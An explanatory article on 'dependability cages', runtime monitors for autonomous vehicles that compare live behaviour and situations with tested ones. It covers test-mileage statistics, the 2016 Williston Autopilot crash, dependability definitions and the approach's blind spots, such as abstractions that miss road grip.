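# Dependability cages for autonomous systems

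## Why autonomous systems are monitored while they run

A dependability cage surrounds an autonomous system with software monitors and adds a component that responds to their alarms. One monitor checks whether the system behaves correctly, and another checks whether the current situation resembles anything the developers covered before release. If either check fails, the responding component moves the system towards a safe state, for example by braking a car to a halt. Adina Aniculaesei, Andreas Rausch and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany set out the idea in 2018, with safety, security and privacy as its goals. Their group has since developed it mainly on automated road vehicles, so most of the examples and much of the vocabulary come from cars.

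In this literature, an autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out its task without step-by-step human direction, in surroundings its makers cannot fully describe. The second condition matters more. A washing machine also runs unattended, but its makers can write down nearly everything that will happen to it, which nobody can do for a car in city traffic.

Driving software usually works in three stages, which *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes as a standard pipeline. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a position and an orientation. Decision and planning chooses what to do about them. Vehicle control turns that choice into steering, braking and acceleration. Errors in one stage affect the stages after it, so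 even a perfect planner cannot steer around a lorry that is missing from the object list.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the software helps with speed, steering or both, and the driver has to watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions but doesn't need a human there. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a human could drive.

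Those "certain conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road, weather, light and traffic for which engineers design a driving system. Tesla, for example, designed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of its Autopilot, for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. NHTSA (2017), the US road safety regulator, recorded that the software did not stop drivers from switching it on elsewhere, so a car may not enforce the ODD given in its owner's manual.

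A runtime monitor is software that observes another system during operation and reports when that system breaks a stated condition. For an autonomous car, the condition might be that no obstacle is within the car's stopping distance. The monitor can check this without being able to drive, because it needs only the condition and the data to evaluate it.

What should happen after the report depends on whether the system is fail-safe or fail-operational. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by stopping in a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps working safely, perhaps with reduced abilities. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes today's driving systems as mostly fail-safe, with emergency braking as the typical response. Emergency braking is a poor response at high speed on a motorway, where there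 may be no safe state within immediate reach. From Level 4 upwards, the system can't rely on handing control back to the driver either, because nobody has to be ready to take over.

### What test driving can and cannot show

Testing an autonomous car before release does not remove the need to monitor it while it runs. Testing before release has worked for ordinary cars, over distances that now look short. *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens* (Wachenfeld and Winner, 2015; the title means the release of autonomous driving for series production) reports 36 million test kilometres for one Mercedes E-Class. Tests on that scale suffice because they rely on the driver. If a test driver copes with a sample of situations, engineers assume that any licensed driver will cope with the situations left out. That assumption doesn't hold without a driver, so success in the sample no longer shows that the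 car will cope with the rest.

What remains is statistics. The developer drives so far without a death that luck becomes an implausible explanation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far that is. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile and R = 1 − F the probability of getting through that mile without one. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is no worse than F, the developer needs a run so long that a car with rate F would manage it with probability of only 1 − C. Solving for n gives

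n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, that the test miles resemble the miles customers will later drive, that the car stays the same throughout, and that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock present it as a lower bound because of the last assumption. If some deaths occur, estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

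The required failure-free distance also depends on the benchmark. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the requirement is always about three times the average distance between deaths. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* gives 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 222 million miles. The same article quotes an estimate by the researcher Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, which would raise the requirement to about 600 million.

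Injuries and crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million and 1.6 million failure-free miles for them. Fleets passed those distances long ago. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) put Waymo's robotaxis at roughly 100 million miles with riders and no human driver, and still argued that billions were needed. That distance provides a good deal of evidence about crashes but not enough about deaths, even if none occurred. Waymo also covered it largely with passengers aboard, so it could not have informed the decision to start carrying them.

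Aslam and colleagues in the Clausthal group give a larger number in their 2026 paper, writing that validating a function such as highway driving may take upwards of 6.62 billion kilometres. The figure comes from Wachenfeld and Winner, who took the average distance between fatal accidents on German motorways, 662 million kilometres, and multiplied it by ten. They wanted a test that a car no safer than present traffic would pass by luck at most 5% of the time, and that a car about twice as safe would pass half the time. They calculated the distance using the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing some number of rare, independent events when one knows how many to expect. Such a test takes roughly ten times the average distance between fatal accidents, with about five fatal accidents along the way.

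The figure of 6.62 billion kilometres is not a legal or technical requirement. Wachenfeld and Winner call the calculation a theoretical exercise based on freely chosen assumptions, and other assumptions change the result considerably. A car about 4.3 times as safe as present traffic would have an even chance of driving about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident and so passing the test. That distance is three times the average between fatal accidents on motorways. Across all German roads, where a fatal accident occurs every 210 million kilometres, the factor of ten gives 2.1 billion. Motorways require more testing because people already drive more safely on them. The order of magnitude stays the same under every choice of assumptions, and a change to the system can force the developer to restart the test from zero.

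### Unknown surroundings, learned components, incomplete tests

The 2018 position paper started from three difficulties, which Aslam and colleagues summarised in 2024. An autonomous system has to behave safely in unknown and uncertain surroundings. Its safety-critical components, including those that learned their task from data, have to remain safe even when their behaviour deviates during operation. And the developers need relevant and complete test cases, which they have no sure way of getting.

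The group's example of unknown surroundings is a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S that was running on Autopilot at 74 miles per hour. The car struck the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. The 2024 Clausthal paper attributes the failure to the trailer's white sides against a brightly lit sky, and adds that Autopilot had driven 200 million kilometres successfully. If that figure is correct, it is less than half the distance Kalra and Paddock ask for.

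NHTSA explains the missing reaction differently, by how the braking system worked. The system braked only when camera and radar agreed. The camera software relied on a large collection of images of the rears of vehicles, and it did not count the side of a trailer as a true target. The radar looked for vehicles moving along the same line as the car, and this one was crossing it. This part of the explanation does not involve colour or light. NHTSA found no defect. The system had worked as designed, but its designers had not meant it to handle this situation.

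The example fits less neatly than the group's account suggests. An industry project sponsored by NHTSA had staged collisions with crossing traffic on test tracks and reported in 2011 that automatic braking could not respond to them reliably. The developers knew of this limitation, but the car could not detect that it had entered such a situation. Autopilot was also a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for noticing. NHTSA estimated that the trailer was in view for at least seven seconds, and the driver did not brake. NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed as a contributing factor a design that let the driver disengage for long periods. The crash is evidence about human supervisors at least as much as about perception, which if anything strengthens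 the case for a software supervisor.

The fatal crash at Williston, which involved no defect, shows why the car industry works with two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise from faults, such as a failed sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise, as at Williston, when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation.

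Both standards, on the Clausthal group's reading, presuppose a complete specification of what the system should do. Engineers break a requirement for the whole car down into requirements for its parts, and later test each part against its own. With a perception network this breaks off early. One can require that it detect pedestrians. One cannot write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, in every light and posture, and Aslam and colleagues regard that translation as an unsolved problem. The network instead picks up statistical regularities from a large set of training images, and the set takes the place of the missing specification. But a set of examples settles nothing about an image outside it. If the network overlooks someone behind an open umbrella, the engineers know that it failed at "detect pedestrians", and they have no more detailed requirement to hold against it or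 to have tested beforehand. (The group's reading suits ISO 26262 better than ISO 21448, whose whole subject is functions that fall short without any fault.)

Machine learning also makes it harder to accumulate enough test kilometres. When a network overlooks a pedestrian, the natural fix is to add similar pictures to its training data and train it again. This changes the system, so the kilometres driven with the old version are no longer straightforward evidence about the new one.

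Tests are incomplete partly because the specification is incomplete. Wachenfeld and Winner list three sources from which car makers derive test cases: the specification, an analysis of risks, and the ranges of values that can occur at the system's interfaces. All three were based on the assumption that a human drives the car. Without a human driver, there are more combinations of road, weather and other people's behaviour than anyone can survey, and each case the developers leave out makes the remaining set less representative. One proposal is to test only critical situations, on the assumption that a car that can handle those can also handle milder ones. This requires a valid measure of how critical a situation is, and Wachenfeld and Winner knew of none.

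One theoretical option is to replace the supervising driver with a safety concept that engineers verify with formal methods, that is, by mathematical proof. If it were provably safe, nobody would have to test the complete driving function in every situation it might meet. The Clausthal group gives its monitors roughly that role. However, it builds them from the same requirements and test records as the car itself, so errors in those records can carry over to the monitors.

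## Dependability as safety, security and privacy

Aniculaesei, Grieser and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Holistic Software Systems Engineering Approach for Dependable Autonomous Systems*, equate dependability with "safety, security and privacy". Roughly, safety means protecting people from physical harm, security means protecting the system from people who would misuse it, and privacy means protecting people from misuse of information about them. The paper's abstract lists the three words without defining them. In student slides with the same title, Samantha McDonald paraphrases safety as reducing personal danger, security as a system's reliability and ability to cope with failures, and privacy as guarding personal data. Her account is second-hand, and her description of security is odd because it doesn't mention an attacker. If her account is accurate, the group used "security" in 2018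 for much of what other engineers call reliability.

Dependability is defined this way for a legal reason. Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. Aniculaesei and colleagues argued that such rules hold the makers of autonomous systems to high standards of safety, security and privacy, and that conventional engineering methods cannot guarantee these at a reasonable cost. Manufacturers' liability matters more as vehicles rely less on drivers. The NTSB could trace the Williston crash to two drivers, but a Level 4 vehicle may have no driver. Aslam and colleagues note that car makers are moving to fail-operational designs partly for legal and insurance reasons, as responsibility passes from the driver to the vehicle's technical systems.

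Liability may also explain the choice of these three parts. An outsider could sue over an injury, a hijacked vehicle or a leaked recording, whereas a van that won't start mostly inconveniences its owner. Privacy fits this explanation least well, because people in Europe usually pursue privacy complaints under data protection law. Its inclusion makes more sense given that the group had in mind smart homes, which can have sensors in the bedroom, as well as vehicles and transport robots.

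### The standard taxonomy

Computer science already had a standard vocabulary for dependability, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, after work that began with a joint committee in 1980. They define dependability as the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. Their second definition, which can be used as a test, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every system fails sometimes, so a delivery van that brakes for no reason once a year may still count as dependable, but not one that does so at every crossing.

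Under this general idea they place five attributes:

- Availability is readiness to deliver correct service.
- Reliability is the continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.
- Integrity is the absence of improper changes to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

Security combines confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information, with integrity and availability, which are also attributes of dependability. For security, integrity means the absence of unauthorised changes, and the system must be available for authorised actions only. Dependability and security therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The 2018 definition instead makes security part of dependability, as did a 1992 forerunner of the taxonomy before Avižienis and colleagues moved to the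 composite definition.

Reliability, availability and maintainability are not separate headings in the 2018 definition, although security covers part of availability. This gap matters particularly for a dependability cage. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an autonomous car parked in a garage with an empty battery, which is safe but not reliable. A cage can have much the same effect on the road, because each emergency stop may keep the vehicle safe but also makes it unavailable. On a strict reading of the three-part definition, that loss of availability doesn't count, so a van that stopped permanently because of a shadow could still qualify as dependable.

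The Clausthal group has dealt with this problem under the name "liveness". In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) call for liveness as well as safety from Level 3 upwards, meaning that the system has to react in every situation and react correctly.

Maintainability is a less obvious omission, but it matters for systems with learned components. Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance after release as further development, so it can introduce new faults. Retraining a perception network is maintenance in this sense.

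The 2018 definition adds privacy as a separate heading. The closest concept in the taxonomy is confidentiality, which concerns only whether unauthorised people received information. A delivery company that shows its vans' footage only to authorised staff has kept the footage confidential, even if the people filmed object.

Definitions of dependability tend to reflect the concerns of the field that uses them, so neither list is simply the correct one. Avižienis and colleagues trace a definition that the international standards body ISO had, centred on availability, to the telephone companies, whose main concern at the time was availability. A group concerned with product liability would probably draw up a different list.

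### From fault to error to failure

The taxonomy also distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service, for example when a van does not brake for a pedestrian. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as an object list with the pedestrian missing. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a bug in the code that merges camera and LiDAR data.

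A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error can also be harmless, because new data overwrite it or the software never uses that part of the state. But if an error reaches a component's output, the component fails, and its failure is a fault for any component that depends on it. If the camera delivers a useless image, for example, this is an external fault for the perception software and produces an error in the object list. Perception then fails by passing on the incomplete list, which is a fault for the planner, and so on until the van fails. Redundancy can break this chain. If the LiDAR has detected a pedestrian the camera missed, the van need not fail. A runtime monitor is useful if it detects the error in time to prevent the failure.

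Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as service that fulfils the system's intended function. The written specification only describes that function and may itself contain faults. In cases like Williston, where the braking software worked as designed, one can therefore call the missing reaction a failure and attribute it to a fault in the specification. Tesla could reply that stopping for crossing lorries was never part of the intended function. The taxonomy doesn't settle such disputes, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

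### One van and three events

The three parts of dependability overlap because engineers identify each by a different feature: safety by the consequence, whatever caused it; security by whether somebody acted without authority; and privacy by whose information is involved and what happens to it.

| | Cause | Who is harmed | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Anything, including wear, weather, software bugs and attacks | People in or near the vehicle | Physical harm, or an unacceptable risk of it |
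| Security | A person acting without authority | The owner, and anyone who relies on the system | Unauthorised access or interference, even without further damage |
| Privacy | Anyone who handles the data, including the rightful operator | The person whom the data describe | Improper collection or use of personal data, even if every component works |

In 2023, Aniculaesei and colleagues evaluated a dependability cage for parcel delivery. One of its requirements was that the vehicle drive itself only while its camera supplied valid images, and the software rejected any image whose sharpness fell below a threshold. Three things that could happen to the camera on such a delivery van make the differences easier to see.

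First, a wet leaf sticks to the lens. The 2004 taxonomy classes this as a natural fault from outside the system. Such a fault does harm only if the system has an internal weakness, or vulnerability, such as having no other sensor covering the same area and no check on the image. With the sharpness check, the image should fall below the threshold and the van should stop. Otherwise, the van might hit someone. The event concerns safety rather than security or privacy, because no one has broken into anything or misused any data.

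Next, a stranger tapes over the lens to make the van crash. The image is as useless as before, the sharpness check gives the same result, and the vulnerability is the same. But this fault is human-made and malicious, which in security terms makes it an attack, even though the stranger never touched the software. Avižienis and colleagues include physical means among the ways of attacking a computer, such as heating its memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that let an intruder past the security software. The taped lens falls under security because of its cause and under safety because of its possible consequence. If a courier had absent-mindedly hung a jacket over the lens, the fault would still be human-made but not malicious, and only safety would be at stake.

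In the last case, the lens is clean and the camera records a woman walking past. All the images pass the sharpness check, and the sharper they are, the easier it is to identify her. The camera has delivered correct service, so there is no failure. Whether the van's operator has wronged her depends on matters outside the camera, such as why the company keeps the recording and for how long. The recording could count as a failure in the taxonomy's sense if the specification included a suitable rule, for instance that the software must blur faces before it stores an image. Avižienis and colleagues treat security policies as partial specifications whose breach is a failure, and engineers could do the same for privacy.

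*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) mentions attackers who put up doctored road signs to mislead a car's perception. Like the taped lens, this concerns both security and safety. A thief who copies the van's recordings violates security and privacy without endangering anyone on the road. An intruder who got into the remote control centre that the Clausthal group connects to its vehicles would threaten safety, security and privacy, because the intruder could watch the camera feed and change how the van drives, as an operator can.

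### How recent surveys group the parts

Surveys and workshop reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly use groupings other than safety, security and privacy. Ranjbar and colleagues, who write about autonomous systems with learned components, organise dependability around reliability, security, safety and certification. They discuss privacy as a target of attacks on connected vehicles, in which someone eavesdrops on a vehicle's messages or tracks its movements. Morozov and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 30 participants from 23 organisations, restate the 2004 taxonomy and group safety with reliability and security.

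Privacy does appear in the broader surveys, usually close to security. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (2026), a review of software replicas of physical systems, uses the traditional attributes of dependability and connects privacy with confidentiality. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan and act on their own, uses "trustworthiness" as its general term and divides it into two parts, safety with robustness and privacy with system security. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, uses "reliability" as its general term. Its primary concern is safety, and it names ten other qualities on which reliability depends, including security, privacy and sustainability.

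The 2018 definition of dependability as safety, security and privacy has not become common. Nearly all of these lists include reliability, which that definition omits, and they use different general terms. The differences are partly in wording. A vehicle maker that followed Ranjbar and colleagues would still have to protect its customers' data, but it would probably assign this to its security team.

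The Clausthal group has narrowed the definition in practice. The delivery van's cage had only two requirements, valid camera images and no collisions with static obstacles, and the group labelled both as safety requirements. In their 2026 paper, Aslam and colleagues still write of "dependability requirements", but they base their argument on the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

### Joint treatment or separate disciplines

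Morozov and colleagues hold that safety, reliability and security "must be addressed collectively". The main argument is that all three depend on the same components. Ranjbar and colleagues cite a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee that gave the attackers control of critical functions, so the security weakness also endangered the people inside. Faults can also compromise security, since a faulty encryption module can expose every component that relies on it.

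Joint analysis may also save effort. Checking that each message inside a car is authentic takes processor time, and the car's small control computers have little to spare. Ranjbar and colleagues suggest authenticating only some of the messages, which a security team working alone would have no reason to do. An attacker could then forge the others, but if engineers can show that the forgeries would push the car only slightly off its path, within the limits of the safety specification, the attack reduces performance without hurting anyone. Finding out how much authentication is enough requires both a security analysis and a safety analysis of the same control system.

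The argument for treating security as a separate discipline from reliability and safety is that they need different evidence. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them by whether an attacker is involved. Security work normally starts from a threat model, which specifies who might attack and how. Engineers can study reliability and safety in benign settings, where failures come from design flaws and bugs.

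This difference affects most of the methods engineers use to justify trust. Kalra and Paddock's formula for test miles treats failures as independent random events, which is acceptable for leaves. An attacker, however, looks for a situation in which the van fails and can then recreate it for every van in the fleet on the same morning. Redundancy has the same limitation. A second camera helps against leaves because they are unlikely to cover both lenses at once, but a stranger with tape can cover both. These are good reasons to collect separate evidence for safety and security, but weaker reasons to design the two separately, because leaves and tape can block the same lens.

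Privacy is harder to include, even in a joint design. The evidence for it is largely about what the company collects, why, and who may see it, and test driving provides none of that. A monitor that looks for departures from tested behaviour also will not flag the van for filming a passer-by exactly as it did in testing.

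## What a dependability cage is and what it assumes

A dependability cage consists of two monitors, a component that reacts to their alarms, and a record of what the developers tested. The function monitor checks the system's behaviour, and the situation monitor compares the current situation with the record. (Early papers call them the qualitative and the quantitative monitor.) In the original design, both monitors work from an abstraction, which reduces the raw data to a few quantities. For a car changing lanes, these might be the nearby lanes, the positions of the other cars and their relative speeds.

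This description draws on later papers. In her student slides, McDonald objected that Aniculaesei and colleagues did not clearly define the cage in their 2018 paper, and that most of the concepts they described were already in use. The second objection is fair, because the parts of the idea had existed for several years.

### From a lane-change assistant to delivery vans

The word "cage" came from outside Clausthal. Mauritz (2019), in *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration of System Development*, a doctoral thesis from the group, describes "safety cages" that Heckmann and colleagues proposed for vehicles in 2011. Their software infers the current driving situation from data such as speed and GPS location, checks whether a control function's output is plausible in that situation, and restricts or blocks the output if it is not. Mauritz's description does not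 connect this check to what engineers had tested.

Malte Mauritz, Andreas Rausch and Ina Schaefer made that connection in 2014, when they proposed combining design-time tests with runtime monitoring for driver assistance systems. Car makers wanted to move tests from the road into simulation to save money, but it was unclear how simulated results transferred to the road. Mauritz, Howar and Rausch proposed generating monitors from the specifications, the test scenarios and the simulated components, and using them in road tests to identify untested situations. The monitors therefore checked the simulation as well as the car. The thesis, which grew out of a project with Volkswagen, applied them to a lane-change assistant and to recordings from German motorways.

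The 2018 paper generalised this work and called the result a dependability cage. According to Mauritz, the paper's engineering approach closely matches that of the thesis, and some of the thesis's contents first appeared in the paper. In the 2018 version, engineers can put separate cages around a single control function, a learned component, a subsystem, the complete vehicle or its environment, and combine them.

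The delivery-van project added the remote control centre and its human operator, but Aniculaesei and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that it never implemented the situation monitor. The van's cage therefore had only one of the two original monitors. The group's 2026 version has both again and concentrates on perception.

In 2024, Aslam and colleagues related the approach to Tesla's "shadow mode", which Tesla announced after the Williston crash. In shadow mode, driving software runs in the background without controlling the car, so engineers can compare its decisions with the driver's. The Clausthal group describes its monitors as an extension of this idea because they check whether the function is working correctly and whether its surroundings are familiar.

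### Tested, engineered, observed and real behaviour

*Dependable and Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, an overview of a TU Clausthal research group's work, distinguishes four kinds of behaviour for both the system and its environment: tested, engineered, observed and real. It gives these terms only as labels in a diagram, but they are easier to understand as sets.

Let a pair (x, y) mean that the system does y in situation x. The four kinds of system behaviour are then four sets of such pairs:

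- Engineered behaviour, E, contains the pairs that the developers intended.
- Tested behaviour, T, contains the pairs that occurred in a test and that the developers accepted.
- Real behaviour, R, contains every pair the finished system would produce in any situation it could meet, whether or not it ever meets it.
- Observed behaviour, O, contains the pairs that the monitors have recorded in operation.

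If the monitors record accurately, O is a subset of R. T is also a subset of R if the tests were realistic and used the same version of the system. If the developers accepted only what they intended, T is a subset of E. The dangerous part is R \ E, everything the system would do against its developers' intentions. Nobody can list R for a car in city traffic, so nobody can work out R \ E. In McDonald's summary of Aniculaesei and colleagues, the cage has the more modest aim of keeping observed behaviour inside tested behaviour (O ⊆ T), which software can check one pair at a time.

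The environment sets contain only situations. The engineered environment is what the developers described, which for a car is roughly its ODD. The tested environment is the part that appeared in accepted tests. The observed environment is what the vehicle has met in operation, and the real environment is everything it could meet. The engineered environment can include situations outside the real one, because requirements can describe objects that never occur.

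A small example shows which of these regions a cage covers. Suppose a delivery van's braking function must brake when an object ahead is 10 metres away. The engineers test it on dry asphalt, with parked cars and pedestrian dummies, at up to 36 km/h (10 m/s). Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that brakes from speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 10 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is about 6 metres, so the van passes its tests. The abstraction keeps the van's speed, the distance to the object, the type of object and whether the van brakes.

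| Event | Region | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is 10 m ahead; the van brakes and stops | Tested situation, tested behaviour | None, rightly |
| A pedestrian is 10 m ahead; the van drives on | Tested situation, behaviour outside T and E | From the function monitor |
| A deer is 10 m ahead; the van brakes and stops | Untested situation, intended behaviour | From the situation monitor, although the van did the right thing |
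| A pedestrian is 10 m ahead on packed snow; the van brakes and slides | Untested situation that looks tested after the abstraction | None |
| A pedestrian is 10 m ahead but missing from the object list; the van drives on | Appears to be a tested empty road | None, if the monitors use the same list |
| The van would not brake for a horse, but has never met one | Real behaviour that nobody has observed | None so far |

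On packed snow, the van decelerates at 2 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The cage raises no alarm because the speed, distance, object type and braking all match an accepted test.

The missing pedestrian is a different problem, because Mauritz places the monitors around the function that decides what to do and relies on other methods to verify the sensors and actuators. If a lorry across the road is missing from the object list, as at Williston, the monitors' input shows an open road and the car appears to be driving correctly. Later cages address this by monitoring perception itself, for example by comparing camera and LiDAR detections.

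### The case for trusting tested behaviour

The reasoning behind the cage has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the developers accepted a test, the system behaved correctly in the situations that occurred in it.
2. The abstraction groups situations that are alike in everything that matters for safety, so one accepted test speaks for the whole group.
3. As long as the system stays within tested groups and behaves as it did in the tests, there are therefore grounds for trusting it.

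The second premise is what makes the approach affordable. Without it, a test at 35.2 km/h would provide no evidence about 35.3 km/h.

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) make a version of this argument for learned components in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*. They write that if the current input is similar enough to the data used in development, the network's output "can be assumed to be correct and safe". Their version is weaker than the one above in one respect, because it compares the input with training data instead of accepted tests. A network can misclassify pictures from its own training set, so similarity to a training picture is weaker evidence of a correct output than similarity to a passed test. The 2026 cage also measures novelty against training data.

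### When an accepted test is wrong

In Mauritz's version, a test counts only if both an engineer and the function monitor accept it, and the later steps treat their combined verdicts as ground truth. For the lane-change assistant, engineers derived 24 test cases from eight scenarios. They rejected two that the function monitor judged correct and safe, because the car had not performed the expected manoeuvre. A car that fails to change lanes may still break no safety rule. The simulations produced 734 different abstract situations in all, but the record for use on the road contains only those from the 22 accepted tests.

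Having both the engineer and the function monitor check the results helped here, but the two checks are not independent, because engineers derive the monitor from the same requirements by which they judge the tests. If braking at 10 metres is too late for a fully loaded van, but the requirement is 10 metres and the tests used an empty van, both the engineer and the monitor will accept the result. The cage will later treat the late braking as tested behaviour. A poor simulation has a similar effect. Mauritz says engineers must not use records from a simulation that misrepresented the real world, but they first have to find out that it did.

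### When the abstraction drops what matters

Mauritz states a rule that a sound abstraction has to obey. Let f(s) be the abstract version of a situation s, and let c(s) be the judgement on whether the system's behaviour in s is safe. The practical core of the rule is

if f(s₁) = f(s₂), then c(s₁) = c(s₂).

Two situations may have the same abstract representation in the monitors only if the same safety judgement applies to both. (The condition in the thesis is stronger, requiring that situations have the same safety meaning after the abstraction exactly when they had it before.) The van on snow breaks this rule because dry asphalt and packed snow give the same abstract situation, but braking at 10 metres is safe only on the asphalt.

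Developers could fix this by adding road grip to the abstraction, but they would first have to realise that grip matters. The thesis takes the quantities for the abstraction from the system's requirements, and it acknowledges that both monitors leave out any object or property that the requirements don't mention. This is a problem because incomplete specifications were one of the reasons for building a cage. The monitors can compensate for missing tests much better than for missing requirements.

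A similar problem arises in perception. Rausch and colleagues show two similar street images with pedestrians near a zebra crossing, but the car has to stop in one and may drive on in the other. A monitor that measures image similarity could accept one as familiar because it resembles the other. The monitor needs to determine whether both images require the same response, which is much harder to measure.

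A more detailed abstraction also requires more tests. If it records only whether each of eight positions around a car is empty, holds a slower vehicle or holds a faster one, there are already 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. Adding three grades of road grip brings the number to 19,683, and the cage raises an alarm in any combination that lacks an accepted test. Mauritz asks for an abstraction that is neither too coarse nor too detailed, but there may be no level of detail that avoids both hidden differences and constant alarms.

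### When familiar situations combine in a new way

The thesis's situation monitor compares one abstract situation at a time with the record, and its logic doesn't yet handle requirements about duration, so it can miss rare interactions. For example, a car might cut in ahead, brake, and then leave the lane just as a motorcycle appears from behind it. Each of these situations may have occurred in some test even if the whole sequence never did. If the driving software carries information from one moment to the next, such as the track of the car that left, it may react to the sequence in a way that no test revealed.

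Mauritz notes that the planner may choose different actions for the same input when several score equally well. An accepted test shows only that one of these actions was acceptable. The function monitor has to catch any others that are bad, so trust in the untested actions depends on the requirements rather than the test.

The tests are also unevenly distributed. In the case study, engineers tended to write the simplest scenario that would trigger a manoeuvre, such as one slow car ahead to prompt a lane change. Real motorways have many more vehicles. The record was therefore best for quiet traffic, where a monitor is probably least needed.

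### What defenders can reply

Mauritz concedes much of this, writing in the thesis that it is not sound to carry verified results over to unknown real-world situations, even if engineers have verified similar ones, and that checking behaviour alone is not enough. This is why the cage has two monitors. The function monitor should detect misbehaviour by the van in known situations, and the situation monitor should raise an alarm in new ones, without anyone first having to know whether the van will cope.

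*Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems through Design-time Verification* (Aniculaesei, 2024) addresses the snow problem more directly. Some hazards arise without any system fault, because an assumption about the environment is no longer true. Monitors built from the system's requirements miss these hazards because nobody wrote the assumption down. The thesis proposes that engineers state such assumptions and derive a separate monitor from them, and it applies this method to a mobile service robot and to software that estimates a car's speed. For the delivery van, the assumption might be that the road allows a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². This is a good solution, but only for assumptions that somebody thinks of.

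Defenders can also point out that the alternatives rest on assumptions. Some researchers construct controllers that are provably safe, which would make a monitor unnecessary. But their proofs depend on a model of how other road users behave, and Mauritz objects that nobody has validated these models in the real world. Counting failures per kilometre can mislead because a car that has driven only on a straight, quiet country road can build up an excellent record that is no evidence of how it would drive in a city. A record of tested situations at least includes where the evidence came from.

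These replies are convincing for situations that are new in some way the abstraction preserves. They do little about a mistake shared by the requirements, tests and monitors. The group relies on repeated improvement to deal with such mistakes.

### Build, observe, improve

The 2018 paper proposed a three-stage development cycle, which Aslam and colleagues summarised in 2024. Mauritz's thesis gives the most detail on how such a cycle works in practice.

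In the first stage, engineers build the cage alongside the system. They rewrite the requirements in a fixed sentence pattern and translate them into formal logic, which gives them the quantities for the abstraction and the rules for the function monitor. Then they run the driving software in a simulator with the monitors attached. A test scenario describes a course of events, such as catching up with a slower car on a motorway, and each test case supplies the numbers, such as the speeds. The situation monitor records each new abstract situation once. When a test fails, the engineers correct the system or the test and rerun the test.

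The monitors read data through defined interfaces and don't change the system's code, so engineers can test the same version that customers will drive. They also must not slow the system down. On a shared processor, for example, they could run only when the driving software isn't using it.

In the second stage, the same monitors run in the vehicle, using real sensors instead of simulated ones. The situation monitor now compares each situation with those recorded in the simulations. If either monitor raises an alarm, the reacting component tries to stabilise the system, that is, to bring it into a state of acceptable risk. The cage also stores the current situation and those that led up to it, because it is rarely possible to tell how a fault arose from a single moment. This stage can begin with prototypes on a test track and continue in customers' cars, which drive farther and in more varied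 traffic.

Recording only around alarms keeps the amount of data manageable. According to the 2026 paper by Aslam and colleagues, a Waymo vehicle generates over 426 gigabytes per kilometre, and the sensors in one of the group's own projects generate about 33. But it also leaves engineers without recordings of the problems the cage misses. The van that slid on snow without an alarm leaves no recording, so they would have to learn of the accident in some other way.

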